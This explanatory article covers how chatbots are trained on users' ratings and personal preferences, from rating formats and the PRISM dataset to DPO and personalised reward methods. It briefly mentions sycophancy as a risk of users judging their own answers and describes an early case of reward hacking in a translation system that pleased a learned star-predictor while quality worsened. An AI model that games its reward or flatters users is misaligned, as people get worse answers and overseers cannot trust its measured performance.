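# Training language models on users' ratings and stated preferences

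## What user ratings are and what they are taken to measure

Companies that run chatbots ask users which answers they like and use the replies to improve later versions. Google's policy page *Feedback* describes how this works in AI Studio, a website where people try out the company's models. Users occasionally see two answers to a request side by side and click the one they prefer. Google records the request, both answers, the user's choice and details such as which model wrote each answer, and uses these records to develop its products and machine learning technology. Training a model on such a record makes it more likely to write answers like the chosen one and less likely to write answers like the other.

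Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some applications use users' votes only to compare models with each other. But some feedback is also used in training. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) report in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to make fewer things up, using feedback that people had sent about false answers through ChatGPT's feedback buttons.

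A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers call a model seen in this way a policy, a rule that turns a situation into probabilities of actions, and write it $\pi$. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

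$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It can then continue a document, but it follows instructions poorly. All later training is called post-training. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order, in which the model first imitates answers that people wrote and then learns from people's judgements of its own answers. The second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is used because nobody can write a formula for a funny or helpful answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one.

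Most of the people judging replies have been paid annotators. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI had "AI trainers" rank replies to the same message, and Lambert writes that professional workforces still produce the data for the most popular models. Annotators follow detailed written instructions, and companies may choose them for consistency. OpenAI screened for annotators who often agreed with one another, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

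Unlike an annotator, who has to guess what the request was meant to get, a user wrote it and knows what she wanted. She has no instructions about what counts as a good answer, and she rates when she feels like it. She is also the person the answer might flatter. Lambert relays a question inspired by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, given the risk of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts warrant). When users rate their own conversations, the writer and the judge are always the same person.

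### Forms of rating

A rating is a person's explicit judgement of particular responses. The most common form in training is a pairwise comparison, in which the person chooses which of two answers they prefer. A ranking puts three or more answers in order, and it is an efficient way to collect pairs because a ranking of four answers contains six. Neither form records how strongly the person preferred one answer, though some interfaces do record this. According to Lambert, annotators in early work at Anthropic marked one of eight positions between "A is far better" and "B is far better", and the researchers reduced each mark to A or B before training.

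A comparison between two answers also doesn't record whether either was good. In a post titled *Stupid Feature* on OpenAI's forum, one ChatGPT user complained that the interface prompted users to choose even when both answers were wrong or practically identical. A model can still learn something from a choice between two wrong answers if one is less bad, but a forced choice between near-identical answers adds mostly noise.

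A slider or a row of stars records both level and strength, at the price of a new problem. Suppose person $u$ finds response $y$ worth $v_u(y)$ and reports the score

$$s_u(y) = a_u + b_u\, v_u(y), \qquad b_u > 0,$$

where $a_u$ is how generous she is in general and $b_u$ is how widely she spreads her marks. One person gives two answers 90 and 80. Another gives the same two 60 and 20. Both put the same answer first, and a comparison within each person keeps that fact while $a_u$ and $b_u$ drop out. But the scores alone cannot settle whether the second person cared four times as much or simply uses more of the slider.

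*Less Can Be More* (2023), a paper on recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products), describes the same problem with star ratings, where some people give five stars to anything they enjoy and others give only three. A common correction is to subtract each person's average score and divide by the spread of their scores. This works if people saw comparable answers and differ only in their rating habits. But it also removes real differences in satisfaction, so someone who disliked every answer can look the same as someone who liked every answer.

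A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer and records one bit. In the notation above, a thumbs-up means that $v_u(y)$ passed the user's own threshold. These thresholds differ between users, and the rating doesn't record how strongly a user liked or disliked the answer. A missing rating is also hard to interpret, because the user may be content, indifferent or no longer there. An emoji reaction, such as a heart or a laughing face, adds a feeling, but it is often unclear what the feeling is about. For example, a laughing face can mean that the joke worked or that the answer was absurd.

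### What shoppers' stars taught a translation system

Recommender systems used star ratings long before chatbots did, and researchers found that people often rate the same item differently on different occasions. *Rate it again* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2009) started from the finding that this inconsistency is large enough to make predictions less accurate, and proposed asking users to rate items a second time to reduce the noise. If a person's ratings of one film vary between occasions with variance $\sigma^2$, then even a program that predicts her average rating exactly will have a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. Researchers call this lower limit on error the magic barrier. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) argues that excellent systems become impossible to tell apart as they get close to it.

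Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) made the first attempt to improve neural machine translation with real users' ratings, in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* They worked with the shopping site eBay, which translated English product titles into Spanish and invited shoppers to give each translation one to five stars. They had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again, their average scores showed no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave the translated title for a packet of bean seeds 1.0, for example, while the experts gave it 4.66.

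The team then tried three ways of learning from the star ratings. They measured the results with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with reference translations. The starting model scored 28.38.

- Raising the probability of each logged translation in proportion to its stars gave 28.19. Shuffling the stars at random among the translations also gave 28.19.
- A second method added a model that predicted the stars and used its predictions as extra reward. The predicted rating rose while BLEU hardly moved (28.41), and a separate measure of how much editing the translations needed got worse, from 57.58 to 64.25. The predictor was giving high marks to translations with major faults. This is a small, early case of reward hacking: raising the measured reward without the quality it was meant to stand for.
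- Keeping only the five-star translations and training on them as examples gave 34.35, which looks like success. But a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, and the whole log, bad ratings included, gave 34.47. The model had profited from seeing product titles, and the stars had added nothing detectable.

A behavioural signal, something a user does without being asked for a judgement, did work. Shoppers typed a search in Spanish, saw a list of translated titles and clicked on one. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for using the shopper's search words in the titles of products that shoppers had clicked. BLEU reached 34.52, and the share of search words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46 to 68 per cent. Plain training on the same logged titles had already brought BLEU to 34.39 and the share of search words to 63 per cent, so the reward added only 0.13 BLEU points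 and 5 percentage points on the share of search words, which it directly targeted. The team had to mix the reward with ordinary training, because otherwise the model would have learned to write titles made only of search words.

Users' ratings may still have value, because the translations in this case were hard to judge. Product titles are strings of keywords, and even with written instructions the three experts barely agreed with one another (0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The shoppers had no instructions and saw one translation at a time. A more general worry is that the shoppers may have been rating something other than the translation, since Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out that the stars reflected the photograph, the product or how the purchase had gone.

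### Priorities, ratings, satisfaction and benefit

The same doubt applies to chatbots, where a click on the better answer can be taken to measure several things. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot for a letter to a landlord who is keeping her deposit. Her stated priorities are the qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, that she says she wants from an AI in general before she sees any answer. Her rating is her click on one of two drafts, and she may well choose the longer, angrier one. Her later satisfaction is how she judges that draft after a month, when the landlord has replied. The benefit is a measured effect on her, such as whether she got the money back sooner than she would have with the other draft.

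A company that trains on ratings in order to serve its users assumes that users rate a response higher when it benefits them more, or at least when they will think better of it later. This assumption may be reasonable when users can check an answer immediately, but poor when they need a month to find out whether advice was good.

The literature often discusses these gaps in terms of "stated" and "revealed" preferences, and a rating can be classed as either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares ratings with a survey of priorities, and treats the survey as stated and the ratings as revealed. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups ratings with survey answers as preferences that people express explicitly, and contrasts both with what a system infers from chat history or demographics. Both usages make sense, because a rating is closer to behaviour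 than a survey answer is, but it is still an opinion that somebody asked the user for, unlike what she does the following week. A finding that stated and revealed preferences diverge can therefore mean either that ratings differ from surveys or that behaviour differs from ratings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### The PRISM dataset

Much of the public evidence on these questions comes from one dataset, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected it between 22 November and 22 December 2023 from 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The participants were crowdworkers paid £9 an hour, but they were otherwise closer to users than to annotators, because they wrote their own prompts and the researchers deliberately gave them no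 guidelines on what makes a response good.

Each participant first completed a survey about their background and experience with AI. The survey also collected their stated priorities, which consisted of a short description of how an AI should behave and ratings of the importance of attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety. A typical item was "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses", which participants rated on a slider from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

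The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that touched the participant's values and two on a controversial subject. Some people held more or fewer. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on earlier scores. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, offering two answers to rate at every further turn. Afterwards the participant rated the winning first answer on the attributes from the survey, said how much each had mattered to the choice, and wrote a few lines of comment. In total, participants held 8,011 conversations and scored 68,371 responses.

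To keep length from swaying the scores, the researchers told the models to stay within 50 words. Most models exceeded the limit, and the average response had 89 words. Chen and colleagues found a median of 57 words in the opening turns, which matter most for comparisons. They also found that a participant's highest and lowest scores in a conversation typically differed by 52 points, so people did use the slider to separate answers.

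Kirk and colleagues chose a slider because scores convert into rankings and rankings do not convert back. They later wrote that forcing people to rank, or collecting both, might have been smarter, given how hard it is to compare one person's 70 with another's. They also could not exclude that some participants gave a bad model the top score because it would be more fun to talk to. The sample leans white, Western and educated, and almost all of the text is in English. And the 2023 collection holds only two of the four quantities, since it has priorities and ratings but no record of what came of the advice. (Two years later, 530 of the participants returned to judge models trained on these ratings.)

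PRISM's most useful feature for personalisation is that every rating carries a pseudonymous code for the person who gave it. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) represents a record for personalised training as $(x, y_1, y_2, u)$: a prompt, the preferred answer, the rejected answer and information about the user, including an identifier. Most earlier datasets lack $u$. Suppose one person always prefers the long answer and another always prefers the short one. A model can learn both tastes if the records identify who gave each rating. Otherwise the two sets of records contradict each other, and the best fit gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. Age or nationality can stand in for $u$ only to the extent that people of the same age or nationality want the same things.

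Companies with millions of raters could easily supply rater IDs with their data, but they have privacy reasons to remove them. Anthropic unlinks feedback from user IDs before using it. PRISM includes an ID for every rater, with a median of six conversations per person from which to learn that person's preferences.

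## How one person's comparisons become a training target

Companies usually train on ratings without regard to who gave them. Each record then contains only a prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_1$ and the rejected answer $y_2$, and they train one model on all the records together. Personalised methods extend this pooled procedure by also taking into account who gave each rating.

### From choices to a reward

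Training needs a number for each answer, but a comparison records only which of two answers somebody preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

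$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means that the person prefers the answer on the left. If two answers have the same reward, she picks each half of the time. If the rewards differ by 1, she picks the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, she picks it 95% of the time. The model therefore allows for inconsistent choices, since someone with a slight preference will sometimes click the other answer.

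A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all records and $y_1$ is always the preferred answer. Suppose the reward model puts the preferred answer ahead by 2. That record adds 0.13 to the loss. If the reward model puts it behind by 2, the record adds 2.13.

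The next step trains the language model to write answers with a high reward. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what people rated, and a language model that chases its scores can wander into text where they are wrong, as the eBay translator did when it learned to please the predictor of shoppers' stars. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

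$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the reward dominates and the further the model can move from where it started.

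### Direct preference optimisation

This procedure needs a separate reward model and requires the language model to keep writing new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed both requirements in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). The derivation of DPO starts from the policy that would be best if the reward were known.

For a single prompt, the objective above is a sum over all possible answers of $\pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

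$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator looks like a policy, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and KL reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its probability for each answer is the starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

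Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. But the equation also works in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison reply to the same prompt, so when one reward is subtracted from the other, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and got a loss for the language model itself. Write $\rho(y)$ for $\pi(y\mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is how many times as probable the trained model makes an answer as the starting model did. The loss is then

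$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_1)}{\rho(y_2)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, and lowers that of the rejected one. The loss gives more weight to comparisons that the model still ranks in the wrong order. In tests without that weighting, the language model could degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

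Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes neither the choice probabilities nor the best policy. Training therefore cannot recover whether either answer was any good, which the comparison doesn't record.

### From slider scores to pairs

Both losses require pairs of responses, but PRISM participants rated responses with a slider. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* converts the data into pairs by treating each turn of a conversation as a comparison. The prompt includes the conversation so far, $y_1$ is the chosen response, and $y_2$ is a rejected response.

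Suppose someone uses a slider to score four opening answers 90, 80, 30 and 20. Converting these scores into every possible pairwise comparison produces six pairs. Tied answers would produce no pair. The pair 90 over 80 counts as much as 90 over 20, although the second gap is seven times as large. Someone who scored the same answers 40, 30, 20 and 10 would produce identical pairs. The conversion therefore removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also loses information about whether someone thought all four answers were bad.

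Rankings can also go into training whole. The Plackett–Luce model, which Rafailov and colleagues show to be compatible with DPO, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best answer from all of them, then the best of those left, and so on. For answers in the order $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the probability is

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

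With two answers this is the Bradley–Terry model again. It avoids counting one ranking as six separate pieces of evidence, but it discards the distances on the slider too. (Single reactions such as thumbs or hearts don't come in pairs, and companies can instead train a classifier to predict them.)

A person's inconsistent choices can restore some information about how strong her preferences are. If she picked the same answer 82 times out of 100, the gap between the two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry model would be 1.5. But she sees each pair only once, so the gap has to be estimated from her choices between other answers that differ in similar ways. If she is perfectly consistent, the best-fitting gap is infinite, even if her preference is weak.

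### Two users with opposite tastes

Consider two users who read the same two answers. For user A the first answer is better by 1.5, and for user B it is worse by 1.0. The Bradley–Terry model has A pick the first answer 82% of the time and B pick it 27% of the time. If they contribute equally many ratings, the pooled data show the first answer winning 54% of the time. The reward gap that fits this is

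$$\log \frac{0.543}{0.457} \approx 0.17,$$

which is close to indifference, although both users have clear tastes. From the 54% alone, nobody could tell this pair of users from two people who both found the answers about equally good.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* proves more generally that a sufficiently flexible pooled reward model reproduces the share of people who chose each answer in its training comparisons, which the paper likens to majority voting. It also proves that the model always fits the smaller group worse, and that this fit worsens as the majority grows. If 80% of the ratings came from people like A, the pooled figure would be 71%, which is 11 percentage points from A's true figure and 44 from B's.

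How much this affects the text that users see depends on $\beta$. Suppose the starting model writes each of the two answers half the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for the best policy gives a pooled model that writes the first answer 59% of the time. A model trained for A alone would write it 95% of the time, and a model trained for B alone 12%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pooled model writes the first answer 85% of the time, so a slight majority in the ratings means that B mostly gets the answer she would have rejected.

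Pooling does less damage where people want the same thing, as they mostly do with factual accuracy. Kirk and colleagues point out that different users tend to write different prompts, so a pooled model can reflect some of their differences by learning one style for questions about physics and another for questions about a break-up. The model still cannot give A and B different answers to the same question.

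### A learned embedding for each user

P-RLHF (personalised RLHF), the framework in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, gives the language model an extra input that represents the user. A language model first converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. P-RLHF puts a few more lists of this kind in front of the prompt. These lists don't correspond to any word, and training sets their values. Together they make up the user embedding.

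Learning a separate embedding for every person would take a lot of data per person, so the framework can build each one from shared parts:

$$e_i = V \cdot w_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} V_k$$

Here $V_1, \dots, V_K$ are components that all users share, and $w_i$ holds the $K$ weights of user $i$. Kirk and colleagues trained such a model on PRISM with 10 components, each 10 tokens long, so the model had only 10 weights specific to each participant. A simpler variant of the framework represents each user as a common embedding plus a personal offset.

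The training method, P-DPO, applies the DPO loss twice to every record. Write $\ell(u)$ for the DPO loss on a record when the model receives the embedding of user $u$. P-DPO minimises the average of

$$\alpha\, \ell(u) + (1-\alpha)\, \ell(u_0),$$

where $u_0$ is a generic user who stands for everybody. The part with $\ell(u)$ teaches the model what this person likes. The part with $\ell(u_0)$ trains the generic embedding on everyone's choices, as ordinary pooled training would. A stranger gets the generic embedding, and so gets roughly what a pooled model would have written. Both teams set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. The model can also receive written information about a user, such as a self-description, and this helps with strangers who have not rated anything.

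The P-RLHF team first tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, using the ten annotators who had judged most of them. The team replaced the annotators' real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. The paper counts this as the correct result, and it is correct under the Bradley–Terry model, because someone who always picks the shorter text has an unlimited preference for brevity and the shortest text has no words. But a real person who always chose the shorter of two summaries would still want a summary. Her ratings could not show this because she never had the chance to reject an empty one.

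In a second test, GPT-4 labelled training data according to six invented profiles, such as a preference for concise or for unfriendly answers. P-DPO learned the profiles from the choices alone and beat pooled DPO in 91% of comparisons on average. It won 70% of the time even against the starting model with the profile written into its prompt. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, following the same profiles.

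The third test used PRISM. GPT-4o was the judge, playing the part of each participant using her survey answers, comments and ratings of other turns. Three versions of P-DPO won between 62% and 66% of comparisons against pooled DPO, which had the same written information about the users. These results come from 76 prompts from 20 people, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. A version of P-DPO without the written information won only 51% of comparisons for these 20 people, but 65% in a larger test with 70 people. Participants themselves judged a P-DPO model only later, when Kirk and colleagues invited them back.

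### A weighted sum of shared rewards

P-DPO changes the language model, and a new user has to wait until the next round of training for an embedding of her own. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, leave the language model alone and personalise the reward. Their method, PReF, assumes that people differ only in how much weight they give to a handful of shared qualities:

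$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\, \phi_j(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_j$ is a base reward, which scores an answer on one quality, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is the weight that user $i$ gives it. The two users from before fit this form. Suppose the first answer is more detailed than the second by 1 and warmer by 0.5. With weights of 2 for detail and −1 for warmth, A's gap is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. With weights of −1.5 and 1, B's gap is $-1.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = -1.0$.

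The system has to infer the qualities from users' comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, then look for base rewards and user weights that reproduce it. A table of film ratings can be split into films' traits and viewers' tastes in the same way. The split isn't unique, since doubling a base reward and halving everyone's weight for it leaves the predictions unchanged, and training can easily settle on a poor solution. The team therefore starts from a standard decomposition of the table and penalises large weights. On one dataset, about six base rewards were enough. When the team gave GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on each, it suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

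For a new user the base rewards stay fixed and only her $J$ weights are unknown, which makes this an ordinary logistic regression. The system also chooses its questions. Let $d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ be the list of differences between two answers on each quality. After some comparisons with differences $d_s$, in which the model expected the first answer to win with probability $p_s$, the matrix

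$$H = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, d_s d_s^{\top} + c\,I$$

records how much the user's answers have revealed in each direction (the small constant $c$ comes from the penalty on large weights). The next question should be a pair for which $d^{\top} H^{-1} d$ is as large as possible. If earlier pairs differed mostly in detail, the system now generates two answers that are equally detailed and differ in warmth. Fifteen questions chosen in this way were worth more than 40 random ones.

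PReF then needs a way to produce text that scores well on the user's reward. A simple method is to generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Other methods steer the model while it writes.

Most of the tests used simulated users, but Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each saw 30 prompts and chose between two answers to each. The system learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of that answer adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers didn't know that these 15 were different, and they preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57 to 77). This is good evidence that 15 choices can improve answers for real people, even when the system has learned its base rewards from simulated users. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was personal, since the adapted answers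 were compared with GPT-4o's default ones. If most volunteers liked more detail, adding detail for everyone might have won just as often. A test in which each volunteer also saw answers adapted to somebody else would have settled whether the improvement was personal.

PReF also needs a first training set in which many people judge the same pairs of answers. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so their ratings hardly overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate users, producing 50 preferences for each prompt.

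### Inferring a hidden taste

Variational preference learning (VPL) also models who the user is separately from what she would like. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each user's taste by an unobserved list of numbers $z$. Instead of storing a $z$ for every person, they train a network, the encoder, to estimate it from a few of that person's comparisons. A second network then scores answers for that $z$.

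The encoder's output is a probability distribution $q(z \mid D_u)$, where $D_u$ is the set of comparisons from user $u$. Two or three choices rarely pin down a taste, and a distribution can be wide when the evidence is thin. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation is the Bradley–Terry objective again, but the reward now depends on $z$. The KL term penalizes estimates that differ from $p(z)$, a fixed distribution over tastes assumed before the user has answered anything. Moving away from $p(z)$ therefore improves the objective only if it improves the fit to the user's comparisons by more than it increases the penalty.

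Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards were far larger for some values of $z$ than for others. This can happen because rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. When one policy has to serve everybody, users with larger rewards dominate its training. The team therefore replaced each reward with the average probability, always between 0 and 1, that the user would prefer that answer to other answers in the data. This improved the resulting policies in simulated robot tasks.

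For language, the team measured only how well the reward model predicted choices, and the users were artificial. In one dataset, two users ranked animals, agreeing on the best and the worst but disagreeing about the two in between. A pooled model predicted 95% of all choices correctly but only 63% of those on which the users disagreed, so high overall accuracy can hide a failure to tell users apart. VPL scored 100% on both measures.

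In a harder dataset, one user always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, according to scores included in the data. The team removed the pairs on which the two users agreed, so a pooled model could do no better than chance. It got 50%, while VPL got 75%. With four users, VPL's accuracy fell to 61%, while the pooled model got 53%. VPL needed between two and eight comparisons from each user, drawn from a fixed set of survey questions. It still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the survey answers were wrong.

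*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) extends this approach by varying how much $z$ contributes to the predicted reward. The contribution is larger when the user's comparisons give a strong signal and smaller when they are ambiguous.

### Comparisons and profiles in the prompt

All of these methods represent a person as numbers that she can't interpret. A simpler option is to describe her in words and put the description in the prompt, as most deployed chatbots do when they personalise. This requires no training and works with any model.

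The description can be the raw record of her past choices, with each answer marked as chosen or rejected. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models learn anything from such a record. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history, without changing the text, so that it described a user with the opposite taste. A model that had learned the user's taste from the record should have reversed its prediction about the next choice. On average, the predictions stayed the same in 86% of cases.

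The models did use the history, since including it on one dataset raised accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%. But accuracy on new examples was only 53%, which suggests that the models had learned from accidental clues, such as which questions a user had been asked, rather than from how the labels related to the answers. Adding an instruction to pay attention to the labels helped slightly on one dataset and made things worse on another. The models had 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger ones that companies deploy.

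If a user's preferences are summarised in the prompt, the model doesn't have to interpret a long list of labelled answers. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short profile of each participant. It was given the participant's demographic details, their description of what they wanted, and their conversations, including which answers they had chosen and rejected. One retired man had used his description to praise teamwork and said nothing about AI, but his profile described him as favouring concise, factual and neutral answers and disliking slang. Including such a profile added an average of 581 tokens to the prompt, compared with 10 for a P-DPO embedding.

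PLUS, a method from Hyunji Nam and colleagues, trains the summariser to write summaries that help a reward model predict the user's choices. The user can read these summaries, unlike an embedding. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, PLUS did little better than a pooled model. It predicted 52% of choices on the dataset with two simulated users, against 50% for the pooled model, and was slightly less accurate than a prompt with the raw comparisons. Wang and colleagues suspect that summaries drop fine distinctions.

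Users can also write the description themselves. Shenfeld and colleagues prompted a model with the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an AI. The resulting answers beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time. PReF's answers did so 77% of the time after five comparisons and 80% after ten. The language model that judged the answers had also supplied many of the preferences from which PReF learned, so these results are only tentative evidence that a few choices reveal more about what a person will prefer than her own description does.

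Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, object that all such methods need information about a user before the conversation starts. They train the chatbot to learn about the user during the conversation. The system keeps an estimate of the user's type, and the chatbot earns extra reward at each turn for improving it. The chatbot learns to ask useful questions, for example about an injury before recommending exercises. In tests with simulated students and simulated fitness clients, it adapted better than a chatbot with ordinary training.

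### Temporary weights

Wang and colleagues' method, P-TTT, published in September 2026, uses a user's past comparisons to update the reward model's weights. The idea comes from test-time training, in which a small part of a model's weights are updated while the model is in use. The updated weights are used only for that user, and the next user starts from the original weights.

For each past comparison, the model reads the chosen and the rejected answer separately. Let $k^+$ and $k^-$ be its internal activations (lists of numbers) at the end of each. P-TTT then changes one weight matrix $W$ in selected layers by

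$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^{\top},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $v$ is a direction associated with high reward. In the simplified case that Wang and colleagues analyse, with a single layer, the reward of a new answer with activation $k$ changes by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-) \cdot k.$$

A new answer therefore gains reward if it resembles the answers the user chose more than those she rejected. Swapping all the labels reverses the sign of every term, and so reverses the direction of the change. This corrects, by design, the weakness that the label test exposed. P-TTT reversed its prediction in 78% of cases, compared with 14% when the comparisons were in the prompt.

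With four comparisons per user, P-TTT predicted 75% of choices on the dataset with two simulated users. The best competing method, which fine-tunes a few parameters for each user, reached 70%. On a dataset with 120 simulated users, the figures were 61% and 58%. P-TTT also scored answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model that reprocessed the comparisons each time, and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the whole model for each user. The experiments tested only how well the methods predicted choices, so they don't show whether a chatbot trained on these rewards would write answers that people like better.

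### Costs, and who did the judging

The methods differ most in what they ask of a new user and in where the cost falls.

| Method | Needed from each user | Main cost | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | Ratings in the training data; strangers get the generic embedding | Training the language model, and again to add users | GPT-4 and GPT-4o; later, returning PRISM participants |
| PReF | 10 to 20 chosen comparisons | Extra computation for each answer | 28 volunteers; otherwise simulated users |
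| VPL | 2 to 8 comparisons | Training the encoder once | Simulated users |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 4 in the tests | A longer input every time | Simulated users |
| Written profile | Survey answers, past conversations or both | 175 to 581 extra tokens | Returning PRISM participants |
| PLUS | Past comparisons to summarise | Training the summariser | Simulated users |
| P-TTT | 4 comparisons | One pass through the user's comparisons | Simulated users |

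Simulated users make the methods hard to compare, because results depend heavily on how researchers build the simulation. Poddar and colleagues reported 75% for VPL on the dataset with one user who prefers helpfulness and one who prefers honesty. Wang and colleagues ran the original code with different language models on their own version of the dataset and got 50%, no better than chance. Shenfeld and colleagues used a third kind of simulated user and found that VPL did about as well as PReF after five answers and slightly worse after ten. Wang and colleagues attribute their result to information lost in reducing a user to a short list of numbers, but this can't explain why the same method had worked before.

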